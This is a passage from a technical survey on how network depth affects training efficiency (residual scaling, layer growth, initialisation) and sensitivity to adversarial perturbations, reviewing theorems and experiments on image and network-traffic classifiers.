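During training, however, the updates to different blocks push in related directions, so they add up directly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the learning rate inside the blocks has to fall as $1/\sqrt{N}$ to keep the total change under control, whereas with $\alpha = 1$ it can stay the same at every depth. Dey and colleagues call the $\alpha = 1$ version CompleteP because it also keeps each block from behaving more and more like a linear function of its own weights as the network gets deeper, which happens when $\alpha$ is below 1. In a toy block with two weights, the nonlinear part of an update shrinks relative to the linear part as $N^{\alpha-1}$.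 At $\alpha = 0.5$, its relative size with 64 layers is an eighth of what it is with one. Dey and colleagues suggest this as a reason why settings tuned on a shallow network stop working on a deep one.

The experiments covered transformers of 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate stayed roughly constant across depths only with $\alpha = 1$. The value of $\alpha$ also affected how soon deeper models did better. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss curves crossed, and the deeper a model was, the longer it took to overtake shallower ones. With $\alpha = 1$ deeper models had consistently lower training loss, without the late crossovers. A short run could therefore favour the shallow model with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the deep model with $\alpha = 1$.

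Those curves compare models at equal numbers of steps, so the deeper ones used far more compute. A second experiment held compute roughly constant by making deeper models narrower. Each model had about 1.5 billion weights outside its token tables and trained on 20 tokens per weight. The baseline was μP, a rule that adjusts training settings for width but not for depth.

| Shape | Loss with μP | Loss with CompleteP | Compute saved by CompleteP |
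|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The savings come from comparing two rules at the same depth. They don't show that the 179-layer model needed less compute to train than the 32-layer one, which had the lower loss under both rules. CompleteP roughly halved the penalty for the 179-layer model, from 0.084 to 0.044. The best ratio of width to depth was the same under both rules. Older comparisons that used the same training settings at every depth probably overstated the disadvantage of deep models, since those settings suited shallow ones better.

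### Adding layers partway through training

Another way to reduce the cost of depth is to train a shallow network first and add layers later. If $P_s$ and $P_l$ are the numbers of weights in the small and large networks, and the switch comes after $\tau$ of $T$ steps with $B$ tokens each, the total compute is

$$6B\left(\tau P_s + (T - \tau) P_l\right)$$

*Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025) tested an extreme case of this. It started with a model that had one layer, or none, between the token table and the output, and expanded it to 60 layers and 7 billion weights after 80% of the steps. The one-layer model has 0.27 billion weights, so by the formula this run takes 23% of the compute needed to train all 60 layers throughout. The run that started with one layer reached a final loss within 0.2% of the full-depth run's.

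The loss jumped when the new layers were added, but the grown network kept useful progress from its shallow phase. Bu checked this by training a full-size network from scratch for only 120,000 steps, the same number that the grown network had received at full depth. The network trained from scratch ended with a clearly higher loss.

New layers worked best when they started with random weights or as copies of existing layers. Setting all their weights to zero avoids the jump in loss but blocks the gradient, so the layers barely learn. ReZero avoids this problem because only the multiplier starts at zero, and the random weights inside the block give it a gradient.

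How late layers can be added depends on the learning-rate schedule, because new layers need time at a high learning rate. When the rate stayed constant until a short final decay, a small language model could grow as late as 80% of the way through training and still catch up with a full-depth run. When the rate declined gradually from early on, growth at about 50% was already too late. In the 60-layer experiment, Bu allowed about 40,000 steps for catching up before the final decay began.

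Chen and colleagues tested growth against a stronger baseline, a standard transformer whose size, amount of data and training settings were tuned for each compute budget. They grew their model by copying a group of its middle layers between one half and four fifths of the way through training. At 10²⁰ operations, the grown model reached the standard transformer's loss with compute reduced by a factor of 1.55. Part of that gain came from two other changes. The grown model had more layers than the standard transformer even before it grew, and it normalised the signal between groups of layers and added back an earlier representation. A fixed-depth model with both changes already reduced compute by a factor of 1.34, so growth itself contributed a factor of about 1.16, or a 14% reduction.

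That factor was only 1.09 at 10¹⁸ operations, so growth became more valuable at larger scale. When Chen and colleagues plotted loss against clock time, the combined advantage over the standard transformer also widened.

*InfiX-V1* reports a similar saving for models that activate only some of their weights for each token. Its developers fitted the loss as a power law in compute, $L = aC^{-0.0597}$, with $a = 2.426$ for models trained at full depth throughout and $a = 2.394$ for models that grew once. The grown models' loss is only 1.3% lower at equal compute, but because loss falls so slowly with compute, they need about 20% less compute to reach a given loss, including the compute spent before growth. The fit forced both curves to share an exponent, so it can't show whether the saving increases with scale, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

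These savings differ greatly from Bu's partly because the studies made different comparisons. Bu's baseline was one large model trained for the same number of steps, while the other two studies compared the best results available at each compute budget.

### The cost of carrying full depth from the start

Growth saves compute mainly in the early steps, when the network has fewer layers. A network that has all its layers from the start must compute them at every step, and these experiments suggest that many of them contribute little until late in training. A full-depth network may be ahead early on, but in Bu's runs that lead disappeared within tens of thousands of steps once the shallow network had grown.

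Chen and colleagues propose that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth only for the more complex ones that follow. One of their results fits this explanation well. When depth was fixed, running the middle group of layers three or more times gave a higher loss at equal compute than running it once or twice. When the model began with two passes and added more during training, four passes worked best. Adding them too early or too late also raised the loss. The timing of depth therefore matters, though these results don't directly show which patterns the later layers learn.

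### Conditions for steps, compute and clock time

Depth can reduce the number of training steps if gradients reach the early layers from the start and the learning rate suits each depth. The acceleration theorems also require a suitable loss or task. In transformers, the scale of the residual blocks affects how soon a deeper model starts to outperform a shallower one, so the comparison between them can depend on how long training runs.

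Measured by compute, which is a stricter test, added depth helps only up to a point. Chen and colleagues compared standard transformers with 128 units of width per layer with deeper ones that had about 95. The deeper shape reached the same loss with about 7% less compute, but even deeper models brought no further gain. Dey and colleagues likewise found a best shape for each model size, with fewer than about 60 units of width per layer in the range they tested. Adding layers to a model that is already deeper than its best shape raises the compute needed to reach a given loss.

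Adding layers shortens training time only if it cuts the number of steps by a larger factor than it increases the time per step on the hardware in use. On one machine, a network with twice as many layers usually has to train in close to half as many steps to break even. Dey and colleagues note that delays worsen with depth, although narrow, deep models can suit machines with little memory, which can load one layer at a time. A network that starts shallow can break even with a smaller reduction in steps, because it runs at full depth for only part of its training.

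## How a small input change passes through the layers

The factors that backpropagation multiplies together across layers affect how easily a network trains, and they also determine how far the output moves when an attacker changes the input slightly. If these factors are too small, the output barely responds to the input, and if they are too large, small input changes grow as they pass through the network.

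### The Jacobian as a product of layers

Suppose the input to one layer changes by a small amount $\delta$. The weight matrix turns this into $W_j\delta$, and the nonlinearity multiplies each component by its slope at that point. If a matrix $D_j$ holds those slopes on its diagonal, the layer's output changes by $D_j W_j \delta$. Applying this to every layer in turn gives the input-output Jacobian of a network with $N$ layers:

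$$J = D_N W_N \, D_{N-1} W_{N-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$$

With ReLUs, the slope is 1 for an active unit, whose input is positive, and 0 for an inactive one.

Backpropagation applies the transpose of this product to the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the output:

$$J^\top g = W_1^\top D_1 \cdots W_N^\top D_N\, g$$

*On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for a single weight as the signal backpropagated to that weight's layer, multiplied by the activation the weight receives. The gradient for a weight in layer 3 of a ten-layer network therefore contains the factors for layers 4 to 10. Continuing backpropagation to the input gives the gradient that FGSM and PGD use.

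The singular values of $J$ measure how much it stretches changes in different directions. The output changes produced by all input changes of length 1 form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes. The largest singular value is the greatest stretch available to an attacker limited to very small changes. For the toy function used earlier to define the Jacobian, the singular values at the point (1, 2) are 3 and 0.5, and the root-mean-square stretch of a change in a random direction is about 2.15.

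A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so the maximum amplification is the same for an input change passing forward through the layers and a gradient passing back.

### Critical initialisation

Before training, the weights are random, which makes the average stretch easy to calculate. Suppose every layer has $m$ ReLU units, and the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/m$. An input change of length 1 then shifts the sum at each unit by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/m$. Over $m$ units, the squared length of the change is $\sigma^2$ on average. About half the units are inactive and pass on nothing, which leaves $\sigma^2/2$. After $N$ layers, the average squared length is

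$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^N$$

This stays at 1 only if $\sigma^2 = 2$.

Critical initialisation for ReLU networks sets the variance to $2/m$, and researchers usually call it He initialisation. The older LeCun initialisation uses $1/m$, which halves the squared length of a change at every layer, so over 50 layers a change of length 1 shrinks to about 0.00000003.

For S-shaped nonlinearities such as tanh, the critical value also depends on the variance of the added constants. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) describes two phases, one on either side of this value, and the boundary between them is called the edge of chaos. In the ordered phase, the weights are small relative to the constants, so nearby inputs move closer together at each layer and gradients vanish exponentially. In the chaotic phase, the weights are large, so the network amplifies small differences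 between inputs, and gradients explode.

How close to this boundary a network has to start depends on its depth. If each layer in the ordered phase multiplies squared differences by $\chi$, a signal fades over a characteristic number of layers:

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi}$$

That is about 9 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and about 99 for $\chi = 0.99$. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, tested the prediction on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST with many different weight variances. The maximum trainable depth closely followed a fixed multiple of $\xi$.

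### Pruned and correlated weights

These calculations assume that every weight is present and independent of the others. In 2025, Dadoun and colleagues extended the analysis to networks where one of these assumptions does not hold. They call a Jacobian stable if its largest singular value does not grow or shrink exponentially with depth. With independent weights, a fully connected ReLU network is stable at a weight variance of $2/m$ and unstable at other values. In their tests on MNIST, networks that started at this variance could still train at a depth of 100.

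Pruning, which deletes weights to save memory and computation, disturbs this balance. Deleting a random share $s$ of the weights multiplies each layer's stretch by $\sqrt{1-s}$. If a 50-layer network loses half its weights before training, the Jacobian shrinks by a factor of about 34 million. Dividing the remaining weights by $\sqrt{1-s}$ restores stability, as long as enough of them are left. In networks of width 256, this correction stopped working when 99% of the weights had been deleted.

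Deleting the smallest weights requires a different correction from deleting weights at random, because small weights contribute little to the variance. The smallest half of a set of normally distributed weights accounts for only about 7% of the variance. Dadoun and colleagues found that pruning by size with the correction for random pruning left the Jacobian unstable. Using the right correction for each method kept it stable.

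The result for dependent weights allows only very weak correlations, and the permitted level falls as the network gets wider. At width 256, correlations of up to about 0.00006 left the Jacobian's largest singular value almost unchanged in networks of up to 40 layers. All these theorems fix the depth and let the width grow without limit. They don't cover convolutional networks, transformers or trained weights.

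### Keeping every singular value near one

Critical initialisation controls only the mean squared stretch across directions. A layer can stretch one direction by a factor of 1.4 and shrink another by a factor of 0.2 and still have a mean squared stretch of 1. These differences build up in a long product of random matrices. Gabrié and colleagues note that the largest singular value keeps growing with depth even at the edge of chaos, though no longer exponentially. The signal available to gradient descent is then strong in a few directions and very weak in most others.

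Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all singular values of $J$ are close to 1. Starting with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, is one way to approach it. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so it preserves length at any depth. The slopes in $D_j$ must also be close to 1. Tanh satisfies this for small inputs, where its graph is almost a straight line of slope 1.

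*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, 2017) showed that ReLU networks cannot reach dynamical isometry. Inactive units in a ReLU layer have a slope of 0, so they block small changes in their input, and no choice of weights can recover those changes. Networks with S-shaped nonlinearities can reach dynamical isometry, but only with orthogonal weights. Deep networks that reached it learned orders of magnitude faster than those that did not.

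Xiao and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to train convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers without residual connections or batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network during training. They first compared starting weights in a 4,000-layer network on MNIST. With ordinary random weights at the critical variance, accuracy was still below 60% after 90,000 steps. With orthogonal weights, accuracy on new images exceeded 60% after one pass through the training data and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

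Orthogonal weights alone did not give good accuracy on harder images. A convolution mixes each position with its neighbours, and thousands of layers blur away everything except the parts of the signal that are uniform across the image. On CIFAR-10, a 2,048-layer network with orthogonal weights spread evenly over each filter reached only about 70% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues then set all the starting weights in each filter to zero except those at its centre, which formed an orthogonal matrix, so each layer initially passed on every position separately. With this method, a 10,000-layer network reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST.

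Networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers needed about the same number of passes through the data to train. The arithmetic in each pass grows in proportion to depth, so training the deepest network took roughly eight times as much compute as training the shallowest. The experiment removed an obstacle to training very deep networks, but accuracy on new images seemed to stop improving beyond tens or hundreds of layers.

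### Trainable without amplification

If all singular values of the network's input-output Jacobian are near 1, a very small input change produces an output change of about the same length, whatever its direction. An attacker therefore can't make the output change much larger by choosing the direction carefully, even in a network with 10,000 layers. So at initialisation, a deep network can be in excellent condition for training without amplifying small perturbations.

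The starting weights that make a network most sensitive to small input changes are among the worst for training. In the chaotic phase, the network amplifies these changes and its gradients explode. Weights far into the ordered phase make the network insensitive to input changes, but also prevent it from learning. Depth makes both problems worse, and the weights that avoid them lie between these extremes.

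This applies only at initialization. Training changes the weights so that the network responds strongly to differences between classes, and the singular values need not stay near 1. A perturbation that the network doesn't amplify can also flip a prediction if the margin is small, as is common in random networks.

### The worst-case bound

A guarantee that covers larger changes, and every input, needs the Lipschitz constant. If one function can at most triple a distance and the next can at most double it, then together they can multiply it by at most 6. For a network whose layers have Lipschitz constants $K_1, \dots, K_N$, the same reasoning gives

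$$K \le K_1 K_2 \cdots K_N$$

ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs, so $K_j$ is at most the largest singular value of $W_j$. If every layer has a constant of 1.5, the bound is about 58 for ten layers and about 3,300 for twenty.

Many claims that depth makes networks fragile rely on this exponential growth, but the true constant can be far below the bound. One reason is that layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies $x_1$ by 3 and $x_2$ by 0.5, and the next multiplies $x_1$ by 0.5 and $x_2$ by 3. The bound is 9, but the two layers together multiply every distance by 1.5.

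Inactive units are another reason the bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with one input can compute $\max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0)$ using two weight matrices, each with a largest singular value of $\sqrt{2}$. The bound is the product of these values, 2, but the function is the absolute value of $x$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound counts both hidden units at full strength, although they are never active at the same time.

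Huang and colleagues applied the product bound to networks with random weights in 2021. For independent, normally distributed weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in layer $j$, they proved that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{N} \left(\sqrt{m_{j-1}} + \sqrt{m_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where $m_j$ is the width of layer $j$. The formula holds for any nonlinearity that never increases distances. A second version for convolutional networks also grows with the size of the image inside each layer. Huang and colleagues concluded that wider and deeper networks have lower adversarial robustness in theory, while acknowledging that training on attacked images seems to require large networks.

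Much of this growth comes from the method, as critical initialisation shows. With equal widths and a weight variance of $2/m$, each factor in the product is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8. The bound for ten layers is therefore 32,768, although the average squared stretch is 1. In each layer's factor, $\sqrt{2}$ arises because the bound leaves out the effect of inactive units, and the remaining 2 arises because it uses the maximum stretch at every layer.

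With LeCun initialisation, the upper bound on how much a small input change can grow doubles with each layer, reaching a factor of 1,024 after ten layers. Over the same ten layers, a typical small change shrinks to about 3% of its original length.

Part of the gap may be real, because the worst direction can be much more sensitive than the average one. Dadoun and colleagues show that growth at critical initialisation is less than exponential even in the worst direction, but their result is for a single fixed input. The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, and some may be much more sensitive. Neither the bound of 32,768 nor the stability result is therefore an estimate of the true constant.

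### Scaling residual blocks

In a residual network, the same bound depends heavily on how much each block adds to its input. If a block computes $h + cF(h)$, where $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most $1 + c$, so the bound for $N$ blocks is $(1+c)^N$. The table gives this bound for 50 blocks and three values of $c$. The last column gives the root-mean-square stretch of a small change if every $F$ contributes an independent random vector of the same length as the change.

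| Factor $c$ | Bound per block | Bound for 50 blocks | Stretch with random contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $2^{50}$, about 10¹⁵ | about 34 million |
| $1/\sqrt{50}$ | 1.14 | about 745 | 1.64 |
| $1/50$ | 1.02 | about 2.7 | 1.01 |

These are calculations about a bound and an idealised random network. They are not evidence about trained networks.

With $c = 1/\sqrt{N}$, the combined effect of random contributions stays limited at any depth, as it does in transformers at the start of training. But the bound, which assumes that all blocks' contributions point in the same direction, still grows with depth, from 745 at 50 blocks to almost 14,000 at 100. With $c = 1/N$, which CompleteP uses for training reasons, the bound never exceeds $e$, about 2.72, at any depth.

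That limit depends on $F$ keeping its constant of 1, which ordinary training does not enforce. For 50 blocks with $c = 1/50$, the bound becomes about 117 if the constant rises to 5 in every block, and about 9,100 if it rises to 10. A fixed multiplier therefore removes the growth from adding blocks, but it cannot stop the blocks from becoming more sensitive.

### Theorems that seem to conflict

Several theorems about depth and sensitivity appear to contradict each other. According to the bound of Huang and colleagues, sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth. *Robustness in deep learning* concludes that depth helps under one initialisation and hurts under others. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random networks of a certain shape are easy to attack at any fixed depth. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021),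 in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved this for many more shapes, but also found that the output of extremely deep random networks barely changes with the input.

The theorems bound different quantities and cover different networks. In the table, $d$ is the number of inputs and $\|x\|$ is the length of the input vector.

| Theorem | Networks covered | Quantity | Result |
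|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Independent random weights | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Grows exponentially with depth |
| *Robustness in deep learning* | ReLU networks whose weights barely change in training | Upper bound on average sensitivity | Depends on initialisation and width |
| Daniely and Schacham | Random ReLU networks, each layer much narrower than the one before | Distance to an input that flips the output's sign | About $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ |
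| Bartlett and colleagues, fixed depth | Random ReLU networks with a wide range of widths | The same distance | About $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues, extreme depth | Very wide random ReLU networks with at least $d^3$ layers | Relative difference between outputs | Close to zero |

### Average sensitivity and the starting weights

*Robustness in deep learning*, published in 2022 by Zhu and colleagues, averages sensitivity over the data and the random starting weights as well as over random perturbations. Its theorem assumes lazy training, in which the network fits its examples while its weights barely move from their starting values. For a network with $N$ layers, width $m$, $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs, under He initialisation, the average sensitivity per unit of perturbation is at most a constant times

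$$\sqrt{\frac{N^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/N^3} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

Under LeCun initialisation, the whole expression is multiplied by $(1/\sqrt{2})^{N-2}$, because LeCun initialisation, unlike He initialisation, does not compensate for the loss from inactive units. NTK initialisation, which comes from the theory of very wide networks, uses the same variance as He initialisation in the middle layers, and its bound grows similarly with depth.

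The effect of depth also depends on width. For MNIST, with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, and ignoring the constant, the two bounds take these values:

| Layers | Width | He bound | LeCun bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 13 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 181 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 16,384 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

At width 1,024, the He bound rises steeply with depth, while the LeCun bound rises and then falls. At width 16,384, the first term almost vanishes at ten layers, and the He bound is the same as at two layers. The claim that depth hurts under He initialisation therefore applies to networks that are not extremely wide for their depth. A rising upper bound doesn't prove that sensitivity rises, but measured sensitivity changed in the predicted directions in networks of 2 to 10 layers.

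The advantage of LeCun initialisation is also smaller than it seems, at least before training. The two schemes differ only in scale, with LeCun weights smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in every layer. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A ten-layer LeCun network is therefore a He network with every output divided by 32. Perturbations move its outputs 1/32 as far, but its margins are also 1/32 as large, so the same perturbations flip predictions in both networks.

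Training could still lead the two networks to different solutions, since it has to enlarge the LeCun network's small outputs. Those small signals also make a deep LeCun network hard to train, and *Robustness in deep learning* describes choosing its depth as a trade-off between robustness and training difficulty.

The paper also restates the bound of Huang and colleagues as a bound on average sensitivity, to compare the two directly. For a ten-layer network of width 1,024 with 10 outputs and NTK initialisation, again ignoring constants, the older bound is about 185,000 and the newer one about 116. Both upper bounds can be correct, but the lower one is more informative, so the exponential growth in the older bound is not evidence that average sensitivity grows exponentially.

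### Why random networks have adversarial examples

The theorems on adversarial examples concern how far an attacker must move an input to change the sign of a network's single output. A linear function is enough to explain the answer. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a unit vector in a random direction. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so $|f(x)|$ is typically only about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. Moving $x$ that far along $w$ brings the output to zero, and going slightly further flips its sign.

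For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so the attacker needs to change the input by about 1.8% of its length. If the change is spread evenly over an image of medium brightness, each colour value shifts by about two levels out of 255. The function's only singular value is 1, so it does not amplify the perturbation. The attack works because the output is small compared with how strongly the function responds to changes along $w$.

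Daniely and Schacham showed that small input changes can also cause large output changes in random ReLU networks when each layer is much narrower than the one before. With weights scaled to keep signals at a steady size, an input of length $\sqrt{d}$ produces an output of at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$. They also proved that the gradient stays above a fixed minimum near the input, because enough units remain active and each layer's output can still change in every direction. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of about $\sqrt{\log d}$ therefore changes the output by more than its original size.

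In a small experiment, networks with 2 to 8 layers learned to separate even from odd digits in MNIST, with each image rescaled to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images tested, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long.

Bubeck and colleagues (2021) removed the condition on narrowing layers for two-layer networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Bartlett and colleagues then extended the result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. They proved that the gradient hardly changes over a fairly large region around the input. The network is almost linear within that region, so a single step along the gradient is enough to flip the sign of the output. The narrowest layer before any point in the network is central to the proof because it limits how many ways the signal can vary from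 that point on.

Changing the scale of the starting weights multiplies the output and the gradient by the same number, so it cannot remove these adversarial examples. Critical initialisation can therefore keep perturbations from growing and still leave a random network easy to attack.

The theorem does not clearly establish whether more layers make the attack easier. Its upper limit on the required distance contains an unspecified constant raised to the power of the number of hidden layers, so the guarantee weakens as depth increases. If the constant were 2, then for 3,072 inputs and six hidden layers the limit would be longer than the input vector, and the guarantee would be useless.

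### Extremely deep random networks

The result reverses at extreme depth. Bartlett and colleagues studied random ReLU networks with at least $d^3$ layers and a very large width. With probability at least 90%, the outputs for any two inputs of length 1 differ by only a small fraction, on the order of $\sqrt{(\log d)/d}$. The output then has the same sign for every input, so no perturbation can flip it.

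This happens because random ReLU layers gradually turn all inputs towards the same direction. If two signals form an angle $\theta$ before a very wide layer, the angle $\theta'$ after it satisfies

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta$$

Two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two, 53° after three and 5° after 100.

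Large differences between inputs can fade with depth even though critical initialisation preserves the average squared length of very small changes. When the angle $\theta$ between two inputs' activations is small, each layer reduces it by about $\theta^2/(3\pi)$, in radians. Halving the angle cuts that reduction to a quarter, so for very small differences the reduction is negligible relative to the angle itself.

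An almost constant function resists attack only because its output barely depends on its input, so it is useless as a classifier until training changes it. The theorem also applies to networks far deeper than any practical one, since $d^3$ is about 29 billion layers for color images of 32 by 32 pixels. Bartlett and colleagues left open how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and that depth, and whether trained networks remain nearly linear around their inputs.

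## Measured effects of depth under standard training

The theorems about random networks don't establish how depth affects trained ones, so researchers have to measure it. Standard training uses the original data, without adversarial examples. Some experiments on networks trained this way found that depth makes them easier to attack, some found almost no effect, and some found that it makes them harder to attack.

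### The susceptibility ratio

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, by Jonathan Kent, compares a network's layers to time steps in a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, where two almost identical starting positions drift apart. For an input $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the susceptibility ratio is the change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation:

$$\psi = \frac{|h(x+\delta) - h(x)|}{|\delta|}$$

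Here $h$ is the network, and $|v|$ is the root-mean-square of the numbers in $v$. A network's overall ratio is the geometric mean of $\psi$ over many inputs and perturbation sizes.

Using the root-mean-square makes the ratios look large because an image contains far more numbers than the output. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 101 outputs, a ratio of 781 corresponds to a ratio of about 20 in Euclidean distance. The scaling does not affect comparisons between networks with the same numbers of inputs and outputs.

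For very small perturbations, a perfect attack would find the largest singular value of the input-output Jacobian, up to this rescaling. Kent's attack takes five gradient steps to increase the change in the output, returning $\delta$ to the chosen size after each step. Five steps may not reach the worst direction, so the measured ratios are lower bounds. The shortfall may also vary with depth, because the attack finds the most stretched direction in fewer steps when the network stretches it much more than the others.

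Kent trained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and plain networks with 2 to 64 convolutional layers on Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. The plain networks had batch normalisation and ReLUs but no residual connections. Training lasted 50 passes through the data, with the same settings at every depth. Kent attacked only test photographs that every network classified correctly. This stops differences in clean accuracy from distorting the comparison, but it probably favours easy photographs, since even the two-layer networks had to get them right.

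### Plain networks and ResNets

The table gives Kent's ratios for plain networks with 32 channels.

| Layers | Untrained, on random noise | Trained, on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

Before training, the ratio grew roughly exponentially with depth, by about 18% per layer between 2 and 32 layers. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) shows that the Lipschitz constant of networks with batch normalisation can grow exponentially with depth.

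After training, depth mattered much less. Going from 2 to 32 layers raised the ratio 146-fold in untrained networks but only 5.5-fold in trained ones. The trained ratios were all far higher, although part of the difference may come from the switch from noise to photographs. Increasing the number of channels from 32 to 256 had no consistent effect on the trained networks.

Depth had almost no effect on the ResNets' ratios, which were 781 at 18 layers, 791 at 34, 854 at 50, 893 at 101 and 847 at 152. Kent had calculated from one test that differences grew by a factor of about 1.44 per layer in ResNet-18. At that rate, ResNet-152 would have a ratio of about 10²⁴, so the exponential model fails for trained ResNets.

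Even the small rise among the ResNets may come from block design rather than depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use blocks of two layers, while the deeper versions use blocks of three layers with more output channels. The ratio rose by 1% from 18 to 34 layers and by 8% from 34 to 50, where the block design changes, then fell by 1% from 50 to 152.

### Whether vulnerability grows faster than accuracy

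Kent concludes that adding layers increases vulnerability faster than accuracy, but the tables support a narrower claim. In plain networks, the ratio of vulnerability to accuracy rose steeply up to 8 layers and more slowly up to 32. From 8 to 64 layers, the ratio changed by −5%, 0%, +22% and +4% overall at the four widths tested. In ResNets, increasing the number of layers more than eightfold raised the ratio by only 8%.

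The comparison with accuracy is also hard to check because Kent gives no table of clean accuracy by depth. Even with one, the two growth rates would have no common unit, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while the susceptibility ratio has no upper limit.

A higher ratio does not always mean that an attacker can flip more predictions, since larger output scores raise both the ratio and the margins. Kent suggests accounting for this by dividing the distance to the nearest tie between classes by the ratio. Suppose a network gives five classes the scores 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. The top two classes tie if both scores become 1.35, a root-mean-square change of about 0.47. With a ratio of 25, the attacker would need a perturbation of about 0.019 (0.47 / 25). Kent's depth tables do not include these distances.

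Kent measured accuracy after the attack. At a perturbation size of 0.01, accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 with the susceptibility ratio, so networks with higher ratios tended to make more errors. This is evidence that the ratio reflected real vulnerability in these networks, and that the shallowest plain networks were harder to attack than the deeper ones. But the accuracies come from the same five-step attack, and a stronger attack could change the differences between depths.

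### Network traffic and handwritten digits

In their 2025 comparison, elShehaby and Matrawy tested neural networks with one to five hidden layers on network traffic and MNIST digits. The traffic classifiers used 78 features to decide whether a flow was malicious. Their key measure is recall, the share of malicious flows they detect. The table shows results under FGSM, the one-step attack.

| Hidden layers | Traffic recall, ε = 0.06 | Traffic recall, ε = 0.1 | Digit accuracy, ε = 0.04 | Digit accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
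|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 53.3% | 76.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 28.5% | 74.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 73.4% | 45.1% |

Without adversarial perturbation, every traffic classifier detected at least 99.9% of malicious flows. With a perturbation of ε = 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation for each numerical feature, the deepest classifier detected none. Its accuracy was still 80%, because about 80% of the test flows were harmless and it labelled them correctly.

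Depth and width both changed between these networks, but width does not easily explain the drops in recall. Recall at ε = 0.1 fell most between two and three hidden layers and between four and five. In both cases, the added layer was no wider than the widest existing one. Adding the much wider 512-unit layer coincided with a slight improvement.

For digits, the effect of depth reversed as the attack grew larger. The five-layer network was 3 percentage points less accurate than the one-layer network at ε = 0.04, but 10 points more accurate at ε = 0.1. The deeper network may have done better at ε = 0.1 because its loss curves more, which would make a single large FGSM step less effective. The digit results therefore do not show that the deeper networks are more robust to large perturbations.

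### Shallow networks as a defence

The 2026 follow-up by elShehaby and Matrawy added stronger attacks. They tested about 2,200 configurations of traffic classifiers, again with one to five hidden layers, varying the number of input features, the nonlinearity and whether the network used dropout, which switches off random units during training. They attacked the classifiers with FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is PGD without the random start.

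Attack success is the share of attacked examples that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. On average, it rose with depth under all three attacks, and PGD and BIM generally succeeded more often than FGSM. The earlier result for traffic was therefore not limited to one-step attacks. The paper plots these averages but does not list their values.

More input features also tended to make attacks more successful. However, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, networks with the smallest set, 12 features, were easier to attack than networks with 30. With no attack, the one-layer network with 12 features missed about 5% of malicious flows, compared with 0.1% for the one with 30.

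elShehaby and Matrawy therefore recommend one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLUs as a "no-defense defense". They compared this network with networks of four and five hidden layers that used every feature and had trained on attacked examples. At ε = 0.5, attacks on the shallow network succeeded less than 30% of the time. Success rates against the deeper ReLU networks exceeded 50% and 60%, and they approached 100% against deep networks with two other nonlinearities, tanh and ELU.

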